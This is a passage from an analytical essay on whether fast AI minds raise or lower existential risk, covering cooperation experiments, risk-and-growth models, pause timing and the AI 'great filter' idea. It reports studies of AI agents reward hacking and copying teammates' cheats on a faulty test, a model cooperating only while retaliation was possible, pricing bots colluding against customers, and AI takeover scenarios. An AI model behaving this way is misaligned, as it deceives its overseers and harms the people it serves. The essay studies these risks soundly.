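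Even a real decline in violence might not make a civilisation safer. The more useful question is the one in the title of Schneier on Security's *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017). If a great war became half as likely but would kill ten times as many people, the expected number of deaths would rise fivefold.

### Cooperation among clever people

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of trade and democracy. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), university students played several games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they earned 48 points each, and if both defected, 25 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player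 12. Defecting earns more points in a single round whatever the other player does, but when the game continues, the other player can retaliate.

The study's various games and groupings involved 792 people. In the main version, participants took an intelligence test on the first day. Two days later, the researchers put the higher and lower scorers into separate sessions without telling them why. Players met a series of random partners, and each match had a 75% chance of continuing after each round.

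Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The higher scorers' rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the lower scorers' stayed at about 40%. Cooperating earned more points. Matches lasted four rounds on average, so two players who always cooperated could expect 192 points each, while a player who defected immediately against a partner who never forgave it could expect only 125.

The main difference between the groups was that lower scorers more often defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated, giving up a lasting gain for two extra points. In games without that temptation, the groups reached similar levels of coordination. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was generally low in both groups. The higher scorers do not seem to have been kinder, since they were no more likely than the others to say afterwards that they cooperated because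 it was right.

This is good evidence that intelligence helps people resist small gains that lead to larger losses later. Arms-control agreements often require that kind of patience. But a state that expects one decisive shift in power more closely resembles the players whose match was about to end, and intelligence made little difference to how they played. The results also come from students playing for about £20, whose differences in ability were tiny compared with the gap between a human and a mind a thousand times faster.

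A wide difference in ability could itself be a problem. In a follow-up experiment, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that people cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew each other's intelligence. The more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower ability. In one version of a game where both players gain by agreeing but each prefers a different agreement, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred agreement. A fast mind would notice that humans were slower without being told, so similar problems could arise between them.

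### Cooperation among AI systems

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, gave language models the same dilemma in seven tournaments. The models made almost 32,000 decisions, mostly against simple programs such as tit for tat, which copies its opponent's last move. The more successful players got more copies in the next phase, and the researchers varied how likely each match was to end after each round. The table shows how often the models from Google and OpenAI cooperated.

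| Chance of ending after each round | Google, older model | Google, newer model | OpenAI, older model | OpenAI, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.1% | 85.2% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 47.3% | 76.8% | 80.2% | 87.1% |
| 75% | not tested | 2.2% | not tested | 95.7% |

The newer models cooperated more than the older ones when a match was likely to last. But when it was likely to end at once, Google's newer model almost always defected. That was the better strategy, and the model grew from two of the 24 players to 16, while OpenAI's more cooperative model died out. Among minds that compete for computing time, the ones that spread may be those that defect once cooperation no longer benefits them. All these models are long out of date, and most of the tournaments ran only once under each set of conditions, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

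A larger study gives the best evidence so far that ability and cooperativeness vary separately in real systems. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models were similarly good at strategic reasoning, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative over several generations, while Google's became much more cooperative.

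Within a single generation of models, larger ones tended to cooperate more. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in games where everyone gains if everyone contributes. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes OpenAI's o3 withholding information it could have shared at no loss to itself, and treating it as something to bargain with. More thinking does not reliably make these systems more or less cooperative, and their makers' choices seem to matter more.

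A model's behaviour can also change when it works with others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and told them not to cheat. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

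Rejecting the cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw the rejected work still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. After three rounds, the cheating rate in the networks was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

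Cheating on a programming test is very different from starting a war, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents may also have copied the cheat mainly because it was the only method that worked. When the networks moved to a second problem, every agent followed the rule. Even so, the results weaken the reassurance Thorstad takes from GPT-4o's answer, because agents given a clear rule broke it after seeing others do so. Fast agents could spread such a habit long before a human supervisor noticed.

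### Cooperation against outsiders

In real life, cooperation often hurts third parties, a possibility the prisoner's dilemma leaves out because it has only two players. Affonso cites research in which pricing programs learned, without being instructed to, to keep prices high together, so the sellers cooperated at their customers' expense.

War also requires a lot of cooperation. If a plan needs ten people to do their part, and each has a 60% chance of doing so, it works about 0.6% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, it works about 60% of the time. This is true whether they are delivering a vaccine or preparing a massacre. The world wars were so deadly partly because governments persuaded or compelled tens of millions of soldiers, factory workers and taxpayers to work together for years.

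Better cooperation makes the world safer only if groups that might fight each other also cooperate better. If cooperation grew faster within countries than between them, wars might be rarer, but each side could fight harder and for longer. None of the experiments with people or models set one group against another, so they provide little evidence about which kind of cooperation would grow faster.

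### Weapons that nobody used

The history of nuclear weapons is better evidence about how capable groups behave. No government has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, though none of their opponents had nuclear weapons. Some of those opponents did have nuclear-armed allies. Governments have also cut the world's stockpile by more than 80%, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

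Most countries have joined treaties that ban biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). International inspectors confirmed in 2023 that member states had destroyed all the chemical stockpiles they had declared. But the 1972 treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. Syria used chemical weapons even after joining the 1993 treaty. Biological weapons are also slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the attacker's own troops, so most armies lost little when their governments renounced them. If a fast mind made these weapons more precise, governments would have a much stronger reason to break the ban.

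The world has come very close to nuclear war more than once. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he did not think a real attack would begin with so few. If the world has been through six crises, each with a 10% chance of nuclear war, its chance of avoiding war in all of them was 53%.

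The historical record is also subject to survivor bias. Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, however dangerous the past was. How much this matters depends on how many nuclear wars would leave no survivors. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 2% a year. Only 19% of worlds like ours would get through 81 years without one. If every such war caused extinction, all the surviving worlds would have a clean record, and their historians could learn very little about the risk from it. If only one in ten wars caused extinction, just 21% of the worlds with survivors would have a clean record.

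Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so the long period without one is evidence that the yearly risk has not been very high. That period is much weaker evidence about engineered diseases or other dangers that might leave no one alive. It was also a period in which people, rather than artificial minds, made the decisions.

### Fear and slowness

Fear of retaliation probably explains much of the restraint between the superpowers. It explains less of the restraint in Vietnam or Afghanistan, where moral revulsion, the opinion of allies and the shortage of useful targets may all have mattered.

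Artificial minds might not share that fear, as Payne suggested after his simulated nuclear crises. Bostrom explains that designers could build a mind that places no value on its own survival, but he also expects most minds with plans for the future to want to survive to carry them out. A rival could deter such a mind by threatening whatever it cares about. An AI that wanted to protect forests would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war, but deterrence would fail against an AI whose goal the war would serve.

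Human slowness has both helped and hurt. During the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ships took long enough to reach the American blockade for both leaders to reconsider. Faster minds would not have shortened that delay, because it came from the ships. But large crimes also need many people, who take time to recruit and may refuse or talk to a journalist. If the ten-person plan is a massacre, the 40% chance that somebody fails to do their part is a safeguard, and a government that replaced all ten people with obedient software would lose it.

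Developers could build some of that safeguard back in. Vaid's experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 show that a model can keep to a rule when its teammates break it, at least in one narrow setting. It is unclear whether an army would buy a model that might refuse its orders.

### Mediators, inspectors and promises

AI might also help people settle their conflicts. A mediator needs to know what the two sides disagree about, because new evidence can settle a dispute over facts but not one over values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments about the risks of AI made by guests on a popular podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, not in what they valued. The researchers also cite evidence that language models can diagnose conflicts nearly as well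 as people can.

Diagnosing a disagreement is only a first step towards resolving it. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which experts who disagreed about AI risk spent months working through their differences, yet their views barely converged. Governments in a crisis also often conceal what they think, unlike podcast guests, who say it openly. A better diagnosis would not remove a commitment problem either.

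Inspection might therefore help more than mediation. An AI could compare satellite images, shipping records and electricity use around the clock, and it might notice a secret weapons programme sooner than human inspectors would. It would also raise false alarms. If it checked 10,000 sites a week and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be ten every week. People would still have to visit the flagged sites, and the accused governments would have to let them in.

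The most ambitious hope is that artificial minds could make promises that others have good reason to believe. Bostrom suggests that a mind could make keeping its agreements a final goal and let others verify that it had this goal. A rising power that handed its armed forces to such a mind could reassure a declining power.

Nobody can yet inspect a model's goals reliably, and observing good behaviour is a poor substitute for doing so. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A rival who had watched only the first nine rounds might have trusted it. Companies also replace their models every few months, sometimes with much less cooperative ones. A treaty that relied on an AI would have to specify the exact version, and each side would need a way to check that the other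 had not secretly replaced it.

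## If history runs faster, does the end come sooner or does the danger pass sooner?

Fast minds might make a civilisation safer, even if they were no kinder than people, by shortening the period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to protect itself. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses an economic model to argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous. How far this applies to fast minds depends on where the danger comes from and on whether safety work speeds up along with everything else.

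### Less time at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk, which is danger that accrues for as long as a civilisation stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since every year of keeping missiles on alert brings another chance of a false alarm. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose the hazard rate depends on nothing else. If technology advances at speed v when it reaches level A, the civilisation spends 1/v years on each unit of progress there. Its cumulative risk is therefore

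X = ∫ (hazard at A) / (speed at A) dA,

added up over all the levels it will pass through. Greater speed at any level makes X smaller, provided X is finite.

If a civilisation takes 100 years to cross the dangerous levels and the hazard rate there is 0.2% a year, X is 0.2 and its chance of survival is 82%. At four times the speed, it crosses them in 25 years, so X falls to 0.05 and its chance of survival rises to 95%.

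If ten years' worth of progress arrived at once and doubled the hazard from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, the world would skip the danger of those ten years and face a level of hazard it would have reached anyway. People living through the acceleration could still easily think it was a mistake, because they would see the danger suddenly double.

X is finite only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and fast enough. Otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed that leaves X infinite. A permanent halt also makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard then stays above zero for ever. At 0.1% a year, a civilisation that stopped would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000. Going backwards would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower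 at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

### Danger from the act of inventing

Transition risk is the danger that comes from developing a new technology rather than from living with it. Examples might include switching on an AI system unlike any before it, or releasing the first engineered organism of a new kind. Suppose the hazard per year is proportional to v^z, where v is the speed of progress. Each unit of progress takes 1/v years, so the risk per unit of progress is proportional to v^(z − 1).

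When z is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. If progress requires 100 experiments, each with a 0.2% chance of destroying the world, the chance of surviving them all is 82% whether they take a century or 25 years. The economist Charles Jones built models of this kind, in which technological development resembles Russian roulette. The only way to reduce the risk is to stop before all the experiments have been run.

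Rushing could also make each experiment more dangerous, for instance if nobody had time to study the last result before starting the next. Then z would be above 1. The table shows how a fourfold acceleration would affect a civilisation with an 82% chance of survival at ordinary speed.

| z | Chance of survival at four times the speed |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 95% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 82% |
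| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 45% |

A real civilisation faces both kinds of risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the newer version of the paper, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, this safest rate can be finite when haste makes experiments more dangerous. It can't be zero if there is any state risk.

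Suppose that at ordinary speed a civilisation faces a cumulative state risk of 0.2 and a cumulative transition risk of 0.05, with z equal to 2. At v times ordinary speed,

X = 0.2/v + 0.05v.

The civilisation's chance of survival is 78% at ordinary speed and peaks at 82% at double speed. It falls back to 78% at four times ordinary speed, 59% at ten times and below 1% at a hundred times. So even if somewhat faster progress than today's would make the world safer, the century of progress in a decade that some writers expect from AI might make it much less safe. Nobody has measured z, and it probably differs between technologies.

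### Safety that runs on the calendar

The result for state risk also assumes that acceleration brings forward everything that affects the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology speeds up but safety policy does not. The hazard is proportional to Ax, where A is the level of technology and x is a factor that shrinks as laws and other protections improve. However fast technology advances, x is 1/(1 + t)², where t is the time from now.

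Suppose t is measured in decades and the hazard starts at 1% a year. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), cumulative risk over the whole future is 0.2, and the civilisation has an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology instead grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, it advances 36-fold in a century, compared with threefold in the first case. Better protections cut the danger from any given technology by a factor of 121 over that century, so the hazard still falls, but too slowly to keep catastrophe from eventually being certain. The chance of surviving is 63% for 100 years and 16% for 1,000 years.

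The danger and the escape from it can therefore proceed at different rates. The next table again uses the dangerous period of 100 years, with a risk of 0.2% a year, and shows what happens when technology advances four times as fast.

| The danger comes from | The dangerous period ends | Resulting exposure | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year that passes | When technology is advanced enough | 25 years at 0.2% | 95% |
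| Each new invention | When technology is advanced enough | 25 years at 0.8% | 82% |
| Each year that passes | On a fixed date | 100 years at 0.2% | 82% |
| Each new invention | On a fixed date | 100 years at 0.8% | 45% |

The last row resembles the world of the amplification argument, where defences and restraint do not keep up. Fast minds would probably produce a mixture of all four, because institutions would not speed up as much as research. Governments could speed up more of their safety work, for example by letting AI systems monitor laboratories, and fund protective technology first.

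### Do richer societies buy enough safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that policy would usually respond to technology, because richer people are willing to give up more for safety. In their model, a society can consume everything its technology allows or give up part of it, perhaps by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic monitoring. If x is now the share it still consumes, the hazard is proportional to

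A^α × x^β.

The powers α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to consumption. Better technology always raises the hazard if x stays the same. But because β is larger than α, a society could make itself safer by spending all its new wealth on protection. For example, if α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A while halving x leaves consumption unchanged and cuts the hazard in half.

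A poor society has better uses for its money than safety, so it accepts new dangers as they arrive. As it gets richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so it eventually starts to pay for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar one that some economists see in pollution. With faster growth, society reaches the safe part of the curve sooner. People who expect a richer future also have more to lose, which gives them a reason to adopt stricter policies at once.

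The hazard falls fast enough for long-term survival only if doubling a society's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic studies that suggest it does. If the cut were less than half, catastrophe would be certain in the long run and acceleration could bring it much sooner, whereas a civilisation that stopped at a primitive level might last far longer.

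Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks around 2049 and then declines. The chance of survival from today onwards is about 65%. A sudden leap of ten years in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If all of future history, including safety policy, ran ten times faster, the chance of survival would be about 96%, according to the formula for cumulative risk. These figures are illustrations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the present hazard from an often-cited estimate and chose some of the other inputs to make the curve easy to see.

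A good policy response can make speed safer even when the danger comes from inventing. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether one laboratory is doing risky experiments or ten, so doing the experiments at the same time makes protection cheaper per experiment. In the model, a brief acceleration can then reduce risk even when z is somewhat above 1. But each laboratory has to buy its own supply of other precautions, such as protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their formula gives too much weight to precautions that can be shared.

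The weakest assumption is that governments choose the best policy. An online commenter on an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may fear this however rich they are. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh makes a related point in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He argues that companies and governments keep much of the gain from a powerful new technology but bear only a small part of the risk, while the benefits of safety spread to rivals and to people not yet born. He therefore expects too much investment in dangerous capabilities and too little in protection.

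Actual spending supports Leigh. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this is a large underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. But the estimate is far below the level Leigh reports from Jones's main calculation, in which spending more than 8% of output on reducing the existential risk from AI would be justified even if people cared nothing for future generations.

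The general tendency may still be real. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses economic models in which societies put more weight on safety as they grow, and says these models "seem consistent with data". It draws a different lesson from them, that safety may deserve more attention than speeding up growth. Even if greater wealth eventually makes societies safer, voters and officials may need time to notice that they are richer and to change the law. If AI made the world ten times richer within a decade, safety policy might lag further behind the danger than it did when growth was slow.

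### Will the danger ever pass?

The argument for speed works only if a safer period lies ahead. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that humanity is living through a temporary "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself but not yet the means to prevent that. Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers the growth model the best argument for a time of perils but finds three faults in it. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, although the worst risks plausibly come from technology. It also assumes that more work on safety will be enough to control the risks. Finally, real governments may not behave as well as the ideal one in the model.

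The first objection applies to an earlier draft. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands his criticism. The second objection still applies, because the model assumes that β is larger than α, and no amount of money could control Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin, if any exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely accept the third objection. They say a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they cite other researchers who think present policy is far from ideal.

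If Thorstad is right that the danger will not pass, faster progress can bring catastrophe sooner but cannot change whether it happens. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year now and doubles with every 50 years' worth of progress at today's pace. If that pace continues, the civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 170 years. If fast minds make progress ten times faster, it has an even chance of lasting only 33 years.

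People who care mainly about the distant future may want to act as if the danger will pass, because only then will there be a distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this point about anyone who thinks the present hazard is high. This is a reason to plan for the danger passing, but it isn't evidence that it will. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations would also have to consider how much sooner the end might come if the danger doesn't pass.

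### The year that progress skips

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord examines a simpler change, in which the whole "internal clock of civilisation" moves forward by a year, so that science, wealth, laws and moral attitudes all arrive a year early. Whether this does any good in the long run depends on what eventually ends human history.

Suppose a civilisation lasts ten years and its quality of life rises from 1 in the first year to 10 in the last, for a total of 55. If its progress is advanced by a year, it starts at 2. If an asteroid still ends it on the original date, its quality of life reaches 11 and the total rises to 65, because a year at 11 has replaced the year at 1. But if it is destroyed by something it invents just after reaching 10, the end also comes a year earlier, and the total falls to 54 because the year at 1 is lost. Ord compares this loss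 to skipping a good early track on an album that gets better as it goes on.

Ord lists the death of the sun, asteroids and supervolcanoes as endings whose timing does not depend on progress. Endings whose timing does depend on it include nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow accumulation of bureaucracy or decadence. He does not say which kind is more likely. Natural disasters are a small threat over the next few centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, so there is little reason to speed up progress to escape it.

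Ord's argument is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, though the two seem to conflict, because they assume different kinds of danger and measure different things. Ord considers a case in which progress is certain to produce a fatal invention. Reaching that invention a year earlier cannot raise the probability of catastrophe, which is already 100%, so the only effect is to lose a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure the chance that catastrophe ever happens and ignore how much life comes before it. In their main case, the danger is a yearly risk that a civilisation can eventually get past.

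Combining the two gives a rule for when skipping a year is worthwhile. If each year carries some state risk, skipping one removes that year's chance of losing the whole future, at the cost of the year itself. When quality of life is constant, the net gain in expected years is

(hazard that year × expected length of the future) − 1.

If the hazard is 0.2% a year and the expected future is 10,000 years, skipping a year gains 20 expected years and loses one. If the expected future is only 100 years, skipping a year gains 0.2 years and loses one. Ord says that if the danger is a transition risk the civilisation must face anyway, skipping a year gains nothing and loses one.

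The answer therefore depends largely on which kind of risk a danger poses. Ord lists nuclear war as an ending set by progress, since only science made it possible. But once the weapons exist, the risk of accidental war accumulates each year, so a civilisation that learned sooner to prevent such accidents would face less total risk. Ord accepts that many dangers may not fit neatly into either kind.

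### Two clocks on one planet

Fast minds complicate Ord's album analogy, because they experience more per calendar year than people do. If an asteroid were due in 1,000 years, minds running 1,000 times faster than human minds would have a million subjective years before it hit. Thinking faster gives them more subjective time before any disaster whose date is fixed.

Other disasters, like the conflict with uploads that Caplan feared, might depend on how much thinking has taken place. If some fatal discovery takes 10,000 years of thought, minds running at 1,000 times human speed will make it in ten calendar years. They will have lived 10,000 subjective years by then, just as they would have at human speed, but their human neighbours will have lived only ten.

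Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% per calendar year from causes that don't depend on how fast the minds run, plus 0.01% per subjective year from causes that depend on how much time the fast minds experience. If those minds run s times as fast as humans, the total hazard is 0.001 + 0.0001s per calendar year, and the average wait is 1/(0.001 + 0.0001s) calendar years.

| Speedup factor | Average wait in calendar years | Subjective years lived by each fast mind |
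|---|---|---|
| 1 | 909 | 909 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 91 | 9,100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 9,900 |

Each increase in speed gives the fast minds more subjective years, but the gains shrink because they can never expect more than 10,000. Meanwhile, the calendar time humans can expect falls almost in inverse proportion to the speed. Uploads and humans who agreed about the facts could therefore disagree about whether to slow down. Many real dangers would depend on both subjective and calendar time, because they require physical work as well as thought.

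### Whether to build it and when to pause

Economists have also asked whether a society should accept the risk at all. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people, and ask how much a benevolent planner would pay to lower the chance that it causes human extinction. The planner would pay a great deal even if the chance were small, and might prefer not to build the AI if nobody could eliminate the risk.

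The main reason is that wealth can improve people's lives only so much. If people already enjoyed 95% of the welfare that any amount of wealth could bring, they would be foolish to accept more than a 5% risk of extinction to get the rest. Growiec and Prettner find that the conclusion changes only if welfare can grow without limit, because a large enough gain could then outweigh almost any risk. Even then, the planner would spend heavily on safety. Their analysis covers AI takeover but not accidents or deliberate misuse, so the total risk could be higher. They also ask whether to take a gamble, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast to move through a danger that already exists.

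A pause offers a middle course. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which studies the course of AI development. Other estimates differ widely. Gan notes that one group of forecasters puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

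Gan's model contains both state risk and transition risk, and safety research reduces both. In the scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard. A month's pause is worthwhile if that reduction is larger than the danger of using the current AI for another month. At the start, the cumulative hazard ahead is about 1.39, so a month of research removes about 0.12, while waiting adds only 0.002. After nearly 16 months, a pause with research at that level would do more harm than good, because the current AI is already dangerous by then and little hazard remains to be prevented.

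A 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the computing power that AI development would have used goes to safety research instead. But if safety research achieved nothing, holding AI development to a small share of a company's computing power would stretch the 18 months to 30 and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The increase comes from the same state risk that makes slow progress dangerous in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

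An early pause would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learned nothing from it, because companies would keep adding chips during the pause and then cross the later, more dangerous levels faster. This assumes that transition risk is proportional to speed. If it rose more steeply than that (z above 1), the rush after the pause could cancel the benefit or increase the overall risk.

According to Gan, Bostrom weighs the safety gained from delay against the danger during it in much the same way in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom adds that a later pause may be worth more, since stronger AI could make safety research more productive. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by letting unused computing power build up. Gan finds that waiting to pause is better only under rather special conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive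 by the end of the period and half of what researchers learn at the start goes out of date, the best time to pause is after about nine months. Even then, waiting leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

Governments might also want to promise that the danger will never exceed some limit and that rivals will not have time to catch up. Gan considers a limit of about 5% on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a maximum delay of one year. Without any safety research, the most advanced AI in the scenario would pose a hazard 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the computing power devoted to it, so the work would take at least 17 of the 30 months available.

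One way to keep both promises is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it and the rest can go to safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario supposes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as supposed, no policy can keep both promises. Nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

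## Does being confined to one planet make the danger worse?

A civilisation that misjudged the timing might still survive if some of its people lived beyond the reach of the catastrophe, but humans do not yet have anywhere like that to live. Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that any technical civilisation is likely to build superintelligence while it still lives on one planet, and that this could explain why astronomers have never detected another civilisation.

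### Superintelligence before settlement

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away, whereas a settlement on another planet that could survive without Earth may take many decades or even centuries. He thinks AI can advance faster because it depends mostly on data and computing and can help to improve itself, while settlers have to cope with limited energy, imperfect materials and a deadly environment.

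While everyone lives on one planet, a single disaster could reach them all. Rival powers might build AI into their weapons and set off a nuclear war that destroyed both people and machines. Or a superintelligence might see people as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and release a lethal virus. Garrett expects the same pattern elsewhere in the galaxy, and concludes that technical civilisations typically last less than 200 years.

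Garrett compares this figure with observations using the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations we could detect in the galaxy at one time. It multiplies the rate at which civilisations appear by the average time they remain detectable. If one appeared each year and each lasted 200 years, there would be 200 at any time. Spread across the galaxy, they would typically be about 3,000 light-years from their nearest neighbours, so most signals would arrive long after the senders had died. Garrett uses a rate of one new civilisation per century, which he considers optimistic. At that rate, lifetimes of 100 to 200 years would mean only one or two civilisations at a time.

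That fits the lack of detected signals, but so would many other combinations of how often civilisations arise and how long they last. One new civilisation every ten million years, each lasting 20 million years, would also give two at a time. Garrett bases his figure for a civilisation's lifetime on the argument about AI, not on observations, so the match shows only that the argument could be true. The lifetime in the equation is also how long the signals continue, not how long the people who first sent them survive. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) points out that technology can outlast its creators.

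### Why don't we see the machines?

Garrett's argument explains why the people would disappear, but not why we see no trace of the AI that replaced them. Probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of its age. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) describes Hanson's proposal that a "Great Filter" keeps the galaxy empty, meaning that at least one step towards a civilisation that spreads through space is extremely unlikely. That step could be in our past, such as the origin of life, or in our future.

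*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) discusses Hanson's remark that a hostile superintelligence can't be the filter because it "should be visible". An AI that killed its makers to get more resources would probably also use other planets and stars. If this had happened to many civilisations, we would see their AIs, or one of them would already have destroyed us. The more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect it to be a hostile AI that expands. Miller's *When two existential risks are better than one* suggests that convincing evidence for both a future filter and a hostile AI might be more reassuring than convincing evidence for only one, since at least one of the warnings would have to be false.

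Garrett accepts that machine civilisations would be well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that searches should then have found signs of them too. This is a strong objection to Garrett's explanation of why we have found no other civilisations, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Intelligent life might be so rare that there is no other example within range of our searches, and still have only a one in ten chance of surviving superintelligence.

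His explanation could still work if the machines also perished. A nuclear war might destroy them before they could run power stations and chip factories without people. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that machines will never become conscious and will therefore remain tools that stop working once people are extinct. But a machine might not need to be conscious to repair itself and build others. The disaster would also have to come before the civilisation developed probes that copy themselves. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that a later filter does not explain the silence.

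Alternatively, the machines might survive but be hard to detect. *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) proposes that advanced civilisations may be common and long-lived but soon stop using any technology that we can detect. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) gives a short version of the calculation, which assumes that we can detect a civilisation only while its technology improves by a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 100 years, we have 2,000 years in which to notice the civilisation. If it doubles every year, we have only 20 years. Faster minds would therefore make a civilisation harder to find, although waste heat from very large structures would still reveal it.

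Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, also expects machines to spread quietly, but draws a different conclusion. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the electricity that 1,200 American homes use in a year. Once machines could maintain their own industry in space, sending such probes as backups would take so few resources that some civilisation would surely do it. Ivliev thinks the simplest explanation for the lack of any trace is that no old civilisation near enough to reach us ever developed such an industry.

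Garrett has explained the lack of signals from other civilisations first by proposing that they are short-lived and then by proposing that they are long-lived. We can't infer much about the danger of AI from an observation that fits both explanations.

### Should the silence surprise anyone?

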